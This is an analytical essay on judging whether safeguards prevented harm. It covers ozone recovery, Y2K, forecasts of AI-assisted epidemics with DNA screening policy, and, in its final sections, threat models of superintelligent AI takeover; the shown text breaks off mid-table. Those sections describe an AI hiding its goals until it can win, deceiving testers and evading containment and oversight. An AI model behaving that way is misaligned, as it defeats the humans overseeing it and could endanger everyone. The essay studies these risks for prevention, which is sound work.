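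WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme publish a full assessment every four years. According to the 2022 edition, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their present policies. The full 2026 edition will appear at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

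Some recent estimates put the Antarctic ozone layer's recovery closer to the 2070s. One reason is that the treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. The negotiators assumed that very little would escape, but more escapes than they expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks, along with spacecraft debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

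### The return of CFC-11

In the 2010s some factories broke the ban, which gave scientists something close to an experiment. Scientists can work out emissions of a gas from changes in its concentration. CFC-11, for example, was once common in insulating foam, and about 2% of what is in the atmosphere breaks down every year. If the air holds roughly 5 million tonnes, it should lose 100,000 tonnes in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have added 60,000. Some of this leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but those leaks should shrink over time.

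In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later, another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using the gas because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global emissions then fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019.

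Emissions rose when some producers ignored the ban and fell when the authorities enforced it, so the ban was holding down emissions elsewhere. But detecting the violations depended partly on luck, because the factories happened to be upwind of two good monitoring stations, and large parts of the world have none. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed adding stations but could not agree on how to run them. They also face a similar puzzle with HFC-23, a greenhouse gas whose measured level in the atmosphere doesn't match what countries report.

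### The two-digit year

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. To find the age of a customer born that year, a program running in 1999 subtracted 65 from 99 and got 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. The program might then reject the customer, stop running or, worse, carry on with a wrong answer that nobody noticed.

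Programmers commonly repaired the bug in one of two ways. They could store all four digits of the year, which was thorough but slow, or add a rule to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The second method was quick, but it only postponed the fault, since the program would treat 2020 as 1920.

The fault was real, and some programs failed because of it before 2000. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers, which kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also test for the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. Chrysler's chairman said that when the company tried this at a car factory, the security system shut down and nobody could get out.

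Estimates of worldwide spending on year-2000 repairs usually range from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. These figures are rough and include spending on new equipment that companies would have bought soon anyway.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A few days earlier, thousands of card machines in British shops had stopped working because they checked dates slightly ahead. The American military could not process data from some of its spy satellites for several hours. The most serious known case was at a hospital in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave 154 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May.

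### The countries that did little

Sceptics soon pointed out that Italy, South Korea and Russia had spent much less than the United States or Britain and had hardly any more trouble. Many small businesses and schools had done almost nothing and fared about as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this case in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), arguing that for most systems it would have been better to wait and repair whatever broke. On his view, as with CFCs, early action should be compared with later action. A payroll program that fails in January and works again a week later does some harm but is not a disaster.

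This is good evidence because it compares people who took the precaution with people who didn't. Defenders of the repairs have several replies, some stronger than others.

Much of the world ran the same software, so when an American supplier corrected its operating system or banking package, customers in Milan and Seoul received the corrected version too. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 dangerous faults, 900 in imported software and 100 in programs written locally. Suppliers repair the 900 for everyone, and only one of the countries pays to repair its own 100. Comparing the two countries would show the effect of only 100 of the 1,000 repairs made in the country that paid. The comparison is still the right one for deciding whether the local repairs were worth their cost, and the sceptics may well be correct about that.

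Defenders also say the low spenders depended less on computers. That is plausible for Russia, where people ran many services by hand, but much less plausible for South Korea or northern Italy.

Another reply is that countries that seemed idle in 1998 worked hard in 1999, using tools and experience that others had paid for. Some had direct help. Russian officers spent that New Year's Eve at an American base in Colorado, watching the same missile-warning data as their hosts in case a computer fault produced a false warning of an attack. Late repairs weaken the claim that these countries did nothing, but they suggest that the early starters could have spent less.

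Failures in unrepaired programs give both sides some evidence. The Sheffield hospital case shows that such a program could hurt people. But if unrepaired programs had been as dangerous as the most alarming forecasts implied, small firms all over the world should have produced thousands of similar cases, and they didn't.

The repairs almost certainly prevented many faults, some of them serious. It is much less clear whether they prevented a catastrophe. A catastrophe would have required many systems to fail together, faster than people could repair or work around them, and testing programs one at a time can't show whether this would have happened.

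### The preparedness paradox and its converse

People often judge how serious a threat was by how much damage it did. When a safeguard prevents the damage, the threat looks exaggerated and the safeguard seems unnecessary. This *preparedness paradox* can lead people to cut the budget for whatever protected them.

It is equally a mistake to treat the absence of a disaster as proof that safeguards worked, because the danger may never have been real. After New Year 2000 passed quietly, a special committee of the US Senate subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted". The subtitle may have been accurate, but the committee could have used it even if there had been no crisis to avert.

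A short calculation shows why a quiet outcome says so little. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that a threat is real and that it is imaginary. If it is real, the safeguard has a 95% chance of preventing any disaster. If it is imaginary, there will certainly be no disaster. After a quiet year, the probability that the threat was real is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 49%

It was 50% before, so the quiet year has taught her almost nothing. The better the safeguard, the less she learns.

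A quiet year in a country that took no precautions is more informative. If a real threat would have left such a country unharmed only 20% of the time, then by the same formula she should now put the probability that the threat was real at 17%. But if the country was using software that others had repaired, it might have escaped a real threat 70% of the time, which makes the probability 41%. The argument about shared software therefore weakens the sceptics' evidence without cancelling it. Several quiet countries would be stronger evidence than one, but weaker than several independent cases, because they bought from the same suppliers.

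### Evidence that can tell the two apart

Deciding whether a safeguard prevented harm requires evidence that would be different if the threat had never been real. Four kinds of evidence matter for the ozone layer and the year-2000 bug.

| Evidence | Ozone layer | Year-2000 bug |
|---|---|---|
| A known mechanism | Chlorine reactions, measured in laboratories and over Antarctica | Wrong date arithmetic, visible when engineers set clocks forward |
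| A comparison group | None, only a simulated world | Countries and firms that did little, but often with repaired software |
| Partial failures where action was missing | Emissions of CFC-11 rose where factories broke the ban | A few serious faults, such as the one in Sheffield |
| Predictions made beforehand | Ozone loss, then a peak and slow decline in chlorine after the ban | Many correct for single programs, mostly wrong for whole economies |

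A mechanism shows that a harm could happen. This rules out cases like the bits of paper that supposedly repel elephants, since nobody can explain how they would work. But a mechanism doesn't show how large the harm would be. For ozone, the size follows fairly directly from the amount of chlorine, because people can't step in to repair the atmosphere. The harm from a computer fault is far harder to calculate because it depends on what people do when they notice the fault.

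Researchers can measure the size of a safeguard's effect with a comparison group, as they did with smokers and non-smokers, but only if the people who took no precautions didn't benefit from everyone else's. When a safeguard also protects people who don't adopt it, the comparison makes it look weaker than it is. Comparing countries could not have shown what the ozone treaty did, because a country that never signed would have shared the same ozone layer.

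Partial failures can stand in for a comparison group. If a safeguard reduces harm, the harm should increase where people neglect it. The CFC-11 case is especially good evidence because emissions also fell again when enforcement resumed. But it shows only that the ban controls emissions. The evidence linking emissions to ozone loss comes from chemistry and decades of measurements.

Predictions are most informative when people record them before the outcome and state what response they assume. Molina and Rowland correctly predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, well before anyone observed it. They did not foresee that the damage would be worst over Antarctica, where a hole formed in the ozone layer. Before the year 2000, the American economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe worldwide recession from the computer bug at 70%. No such recession came. He made the forecast while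 repairs were under way and presumably allowed for them, so the success of the repairs is not a full defense of it. The outcome doesn't refute the forecast either, since he had left a 30% chance that no such recession would occur.

A forecast is easier to check if it states the risk both with and without the safeguard, whether the safeguard is a treaty on refrigerants or an agreement between AI developers to slow down. If people adopt the safeguard, only the estimate that assumed it can be compared with what happens. Support for the other estimate has to come from an understanding of how the harm would occur, from places where people neglected the safeguard, or from a model that has already predicted something else correctly.

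## Epidemics made with the help of AI

Starting an epidemic deliberately takes knowledge, laboratory skill and materials. Some biologists and security experts fear that AI will supply enough of the knowledge for many more people to attempt it. Forecasters have estimated the probability of such an epidemic both with and without particular safeguards, which makes this perhaps the most carefully quantified AI danger.

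The main study is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. They asked each person how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then how the answer would change if AI had certain abilities. The table shows the experts' median answers.

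| Condition | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| None (the overall forecast) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but two safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The test has questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The superforecasters made similar forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the two safeguards. First, the developers of the most advanced AI models keep them private and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse. Second, the major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The 0.4% is for both safeguards together,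 so it doesn't show what either would achieve alone.

### How much of the risk the safeguards remove

In the influenza scenario, AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards then lower it to 0.4%. The safeguards therefore remove about 89% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), but only 68% of the total risk (0.85 of 1.25 points).

The 89% figure measures how far safeguards can make up for the spread of dangerous knowledge, and the 68% figure measures how much safer people would be. By either measure, the epidemic is avoidable in any given year if AI companies and governments act. Such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so lowering its yearly probability by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, provided any epidemics that still occurred were no deadlier.

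The 89% figure is probably too high, for two reasons. The first is that DNA screening could also stop an attacker who never used AI. If screening lowered the risk from everything except AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, half of the remaining 0.4% risk would be due to AI. The safeguards would then have cut AI's contribution from 0.95 percentage points to 0.2, a reduction of 79%.

The other reason is that the 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it already allows for some progress in AI by 2028. If an expert gives the influenza scenario a 10% chance, the formula for the overall probability implies that she estimates the risk without that ability at about 0.19%, since 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.19 is roughly 0.3. AI then adds about 1.06 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 80% of that increase.

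### What a median can hide

These calculations treat the medians as one person's opinions, but the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to another. An example with three imaginary experts shows what can happen.

| | Overall forecast | If AI has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.25% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expert C | 1.3% | 1.3% |
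| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% |

The medians match those in the real study, and the second is about four times the first. But two of the three experts think the ability makes no difference, so the median change is zero. The real answers were probably less contrived. Finding out how much the typical expert thinks a safeguard would help requires calculating each expert's change and then taking the median of those changes.

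Forecasters also disagree widely, which a median doesn't show. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later FRI survey of 77 forecasters, in which the median for a similar event was again 0.3%. But a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower, and a quarter were 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high.

When answers are this spread out, the mean can be well above the median. Even if everybody gave the lowest answer consistent with these figures, the mean would be about 0.33%, and a single forecaster who answered 20% would raise it by 0.26 percentage points. The gap is wider for the broader question of existential risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers, whose median was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%.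 A median limits the influence of careless answers, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, and some of them may know something the others don't.

All these figures are judgements, because nobody can count epidemics of this kind in 2028 the way researchers have counted thousands of lung cancer cases to estimate the risk to smokers. Even a decade without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.3% rather than 1.25%, since the probability of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 88% at the higher.

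The answers also seem slightly inconsistent. An AI that enables half of non-experts to make a virus sounds far more dangerous than one that does well on a written test, yet the median risk was 1.25% for the virus-making AI and 1.5% for the test-taking one. Perhaps the experts were less afraid of influenza than of other viruses, or perhaps their estimates were too imprecise for a difference of a quarter of a percentage point to be meaningful.

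### Avoidable this year and avoidable for good

A harm that is unlikely in any one year can still be likely over a lifetime. If the risk is p every year, the chance of at least one epidemic in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for each of the three medians. The forecasters estimated the risk only for 2028, so the figures for longer periods assume that it stays the same.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 200 years |
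|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (overall forecast) | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.4% (AI with safeguards) | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1.25% (AI without safeguards) | 12% | 47% | 92% |

With the safeguards, people would have a good chance of avoiding such an epidemic for 50 years. Over 200 years, at least one would be more likely than not, even if the safeguards worked exactly as the experts expect every year.

Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes the harm practically certain if one waits long enough. To prevent this, people have to keep lowering the risk. It isn't enough for it to fall every year, since it has to fall fast enough for the sum of all the yearly risks to stay finite. If p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second year given that nothing happened in the first, and so on, the chance of never having an epidemic is:

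(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If no single year's risk is 100%, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

Suppose the yearly risk of an epidemic starts at 1.25% and people reduce it by a twentieth every year. The yearly risks then add up to 1.25/0.05, or 25 percentage points, and the chance that an epidemic ever happens is about 22%. If the risk instead stops falling at 0.1% because nobody can reduce it further, the sum of the yearly risks is infinite and an epidemic will eventually happen, although the chance would take several centuries to reach one half.

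An infinite sum of yearly risks may not matter in practice. If the risk is 1.25% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum is also infinite, but it grows very slowly. The chance of an epidemic is only about 5 or 6% after 50 years, and would take more than 10²³ years to reach 50%. A government should care about the sum over the period it can influence, and about whether the risk is falling or has stopped falling.

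Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the long-run figure. If someone thinks the true yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.6%, their average estimate is 0.3% for one year and 13% for 50 years, close to the 14% in the table. But their estimate can never exceed 50% over any number of years, because they think there is an even chance that the danger doesn't exist. Only someone who is sure that the risk is real and will persist can conclude that a small yearly risk makes harm certain in the long run.

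Even then, the harm isn't a determined outcome, because people can choose to lower the risk further. But they have to keep doing this, since each year brings new AI models and laboratory methods, and a safeguard that works now may need replacing in a few years.

### A test that AI passed early

Most experts in the FRI study also predicted that AI would match the top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before FRI published the forecasts. FRI thinks AI has probably also reached a second threshold the experts were asked about, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

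An AI's high score on a written test helps an attacker only if people can turn its answers into work in a laboratory, so the score alone does not show that the risk has already risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 examined whether people could do this.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The three main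 tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference too could be due to chance. The people with AI also got further through the tasks on average, even when they didn't finish. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people, made no difference or helped substantially.

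Few people succeeded in either group, which makes the main result weak evidence. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose somebody thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. A trial would fail to detect a real doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if there were no effect. After the result, she should put the probability of a doubling at 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or 40%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives 22%. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it hardly tells us whether there is a moderate one. (The slightly lower success rate with AI pushes both figures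 down a little further.)

### Why a high score didn't help more

The participants' records suggest why an AI that matches virologists on a test did so little for beginners. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask and can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

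Beginners gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a range of biology questions and let some of them use several models over long periods. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. The contrast supports the view that beginners in 2025 mainly lacked practical skill rather than information.

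AI may help trained biologists more than beginners, because they could use its advice better and notice more of its mistakes, though there are far fewer of them. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates and found that they wrote markedly better plans with AI than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with trained biologists.

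Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they split the work into separate tasks. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models. AI companies have released much stronger ones since the trial ended in August 2025, and researchers have not yet reported results from a comparable trial of them.

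### What the forecasters changed their minds about

Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists among the forecasters were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the 30 superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. These groups are small, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

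In the first study, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, but in the second they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Someone who corrected only the first mistake would conclude that the danger was arriving years earlier than expected.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The small change is reasonable, because much of the risk doesn't depend on whether beginners can use AI. Parry and colleagues count accidental releases from laboratories as well as attacks. They also count outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage but kill fewer than 100,000 people, so their figures don't match those of the first study exactly.

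The new group's answer of 0.3% is puzzling when compared with the first study, in which the median risk was 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. FRI had announced that this had happened before the second survey began, so the new group might have been expected to answer about 1.5%, or more, since their broader definition covered more events.

They were different people, which could explain some of the gap. But the meaning of a conditional forecast can also change once its condition is met. In early 2025, an expert asked to imagine an AI as good as the best virologists may have imagined one that was powerful in many other ways too. The 1.5% would then be her estimate for a world with that more powerful AI. When an AI matched the virologists' score without those other abilities, the result was less alarming.

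The forecasters also said that their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without. They don't expect this soon. Their median forecast is that 7% of beginners would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure deserves little confidence, given how badly the first group predicted the pace of progress on tests, but it is still useful because a repeat of the trial could prove it wrong.

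### From voluntary to compulsory screening

The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% depends on safeguards that the forecasters were asked to assume, and actual measures may be weaker. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from weapons and cyberattacks involving AI at 21% if governments and organisations carry on as usual, and 12% if they take practical, cost-effective measures. That is a reduction of about 43%, compared with 68% in the FRI study. The two studies cover different harms, so the figures are not directly comparable, but modest measures would plausibly do less than strict ones.

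Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds from a sequence stored on a computer. Researchers routinely order it from specialised companies, which can *screen* an order by checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This safeguard doesn't depend on which AI model, if any, the customer used.

Companies have voluntarily screened orders for synthetic DNA for about two decades. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The American government later issued guidance that recommended screening but did not require it, and in 2024 it issued a framework for federally funded research. A stricter standard under the framework was due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has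 No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) points out that less than two weeks before that date, the government had still not published the guidance it had promised on how to apply the standard.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a new policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for research in the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening software instead of relying on their word. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred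 from new federal money for up to five years.

This improves on voluntary screening but falls well short of what the forecasters were asked to assume. It takes full effect only in October 2027. It does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who receive no federal money, and a later administration could revise it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts whether NIST will get enough money to do its part, according to Wang Fang's 2026 report in *China Science Daily*, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

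The policy may lead to more screening than it requires, because a supplier that has to screen orders from universities might find it simpler to screen everybody's. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that many will. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening. Screening 90% of all orders also wouldn't necessarily catch 90% of attackers, because attackers have a reason to avoid suppliers that screen.

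Only Congress can extend the duty to the whole American market. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do so, S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The Department of Commerce would have to write the rules within a year of the law passing and review them at least every two years. Inspectors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages. A second bill, H.R. 10197, has been in a House committee since 31 August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Even if Congress did so at once, the rules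 might not be ready until 2028, the year of the forecasts.

Politics may be less of an obstacle here than it is for most AI safeguards. The bills have support from both parties, and major American DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market, because firms that screen orders now compete with firms that don't. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the letter as calling this "a rare moment of agreement" among groups that are often at odds. The case for screening doesn't depend on the AI companies' motives, though they have an interest in a safeguard that other firms would have to operate.

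Screening laws would also have to cover other major economies to match the forecasters' assumption. The British government published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep access to the American market. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked similarly, though they were part of an agreement that nearly every country eventually joined.

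Even Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and helped to pay for the novice trial, doesn't expect complete coverage soon. Its goals for 2030, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers only to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would both screen and pass the tests.

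DNA screening cannot prevent an accident with a virus that a laboratory already holds. An American policy of July 2026 addresses part of that risk by ending federal funding for research that could make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Like the screening policy, it works mainly through federal grants. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University therefore argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well, since these would reduce deaths from an epidemic whether it began deliberately, accidentally or naturally.

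### Models that anyone can download

The other safeguard in the forecast is harder to put in place. When a company runs an AI model on its own computers, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Some companies instead release *open-weight* models. They publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Users can then retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company can't see what they do with it. Nor can the company take back the copies already in circulation, even if such releases stop.

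Researchers can study open-weight models closely, and small firms and poorer countries can use them without depending on a few large companies. A ban would take away those benefits, and it would have to apply to companies in China as well as the United States, since both produce strong open-weight models.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best private ones. While that remains so, protections on private models delay the spread of a dangerous ability but don't prevent it. Even keeping the most advanced models private, which the forecasters were asked to assume, may not be enough. An open-weight model becomes dangerous once it can help a beginner make a virus, even if private models have advanced further by then.

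The delay is useful if people use it to prepare, for example by extending DNA screening or stockpiling vaccines. Several barriers together can also be stronger than any one of them, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. But a few months is short compared with the time governments take to act. If a private model gained a dangerous ability in January 2027 and an open-weight model gained the same ability six months later, anyone could download that model in July, three months before the American screening policy takes full effect.

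## Loss of control over superintelligent AI

Some researchers think a superintelligent AI that escaped human control could stop people from ever regaining it. If they are right, safeguards have to work the first time, whereas survivors of an epidemic can improve theirs before the next one. Even if a safeguard could work, people might not adopt it.

### A forecast that begins with "if"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claim that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They don't think anyone has to build it, and the safeguard they propose is not building it.

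Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers, and many different goals could produce the same scores. The two writers compare training with natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Those ancestors' descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI's goals might match its makers' wishes in training and depart from them once it has new options.

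Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. An AI could therefore kill people without hating them, by using up the land and energy they need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI far more capable than people to win any conflict with humanity, and to hide its intentions until it is sure of winning.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) split this argument into four parts in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They study *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and they treat the book as a safety case in reverse.

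| Part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reachable | Present methods can produce superintelligent AI, and no barrier will stop them |
| Unaligned | Its goals would not protect human survival, because developers can neither specify nor inspect what training produces |
| Overpowers | It would gain a decisive advantage over people and evade containment |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure would be final, and nobody would get a usable warning |

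If each of the four parts has a 90% chance of being true given the parts before it, the chance that all are true is about 66%. For the whole argument to be 95% likely, each part would have to be almost 99% likely. The book's title expresses more than 95% confidence in the whole argument.

Yudkowsky objects to this kind of arithmetic, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who split a prediction into steps tend to give each step a moderate probability without asking how likely it is once the earlier steps have come true, so their product is too low. He has a point here, because an AI that could overpower humanity could probably also hide its plans. Someone who grants the third part should therefore find much of the fourth easy to accept.

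The claim about what would happen if present methods produced superintelligent AI does not logically depend on whether they can. If they can't, nobody will ever test the claim, and there is nothing to prevent. Whether they can matters for deciding how much to give up for prevention.

Yudkowsky and Soares have also drafted a treaty whose members would agree not to build superintelligent AI or do anything that materially advances towards it, since nobody knows how much further progress would be enough. This safety margin makes sense if nobody can tell where the danger begins, but the banned research might have led to new medicines or cheaper energy. Barrett and colleagues point out that the case for the treaty also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that governments must sign it now. They find that the book argues for these two claims far less fully.

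Not building superintelligent AI is about as reliable as a safeguard against losing control of it can be, as long as no one builds it. But the book's argument doesn't cover the catastrophes that people could cause with weaker AI, including some that Critch and Tsimerman describe.

Barrett and colleagues describe both decisions as reversible, since a government could sign and later withdraw, or refuse and later sign. But if the fourth part of the argument is true, refusing would be harder to reverse. A government that signed by mistake would lose some years of progress, while one that refused by mistake might not find out until signing could no longer help.

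### A chain of failures

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki examine the same danger in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by asking what would have to go wrong. They describe six failures that could lead from a misaligned AI to permanent ruin:

1. Alignment fails, so the system pursues something its designers would reject.
2. Evaluation fails, because testers miss the danger or misjudge it.
3. Containment fails, so the system can affect the world on a large scale.
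4. Governance fails, and companies or regulators let the system operate anyway.
5. Intervention fails, because nobody stops the harm in time.
6. Recovery fails, and the survivors cannot rebuild or regain control of their future.

A safeguard that works at any of these points can interrupt the sequence. A misaligned system with few permissions may do little damage, and a company may decide not to release a system that testers have found dangerous. The steps can occur in a different order, and some disasters would skip one. For example, someone who uses AI to attack others needs a system that follows instructions accurately, so the attack wouldn't require misalignment.

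Containment of a superintelligent AI can fail without any escape, because operators often grant AI systems broad access for convenience. Intervention can fail even when a company has a working off switch, if hospitals or power grids cannot operate without the system.

The Sienickis also warn that several barriers can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, institutions, AI model or mistaken assumption. For example, if a company uses one AI model to write software and three copies of that model to check it, it has fewer than three independent checks. They therefore recommend that actions with more serious possible consequences require stronger authorisation, through checks that share fewer weaknesses.

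This warning is central to the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. In an ordinary accident, the gaps in several barriers have to line up by chance. A superintelligent AI with bad goals would search for those gaps, like a burglar trying every door, and the same intelligence might let it deceive its testers, evade containment and outpace anyone trying to stop it. Three of the six barriers would then share one weakness, because they would all be less capable than the system they are supposed to control.

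The Sienickis counter that intelligence alone doesn't give a system power, because it needs resources, access and authority too, and people can limit these. Some barriers also act before a dangerous system exists to outwit them, such as a regulator's refusal to let anyone build it.

The paper shows where a disaster could be stopped, but it doesn't show that it would be, and it gives no probabilities.

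### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive advanced AI. They consider the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises must be false. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The philosophers look a few thousand years ahead.

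| Survival story | Why people survive | Main difficulty |
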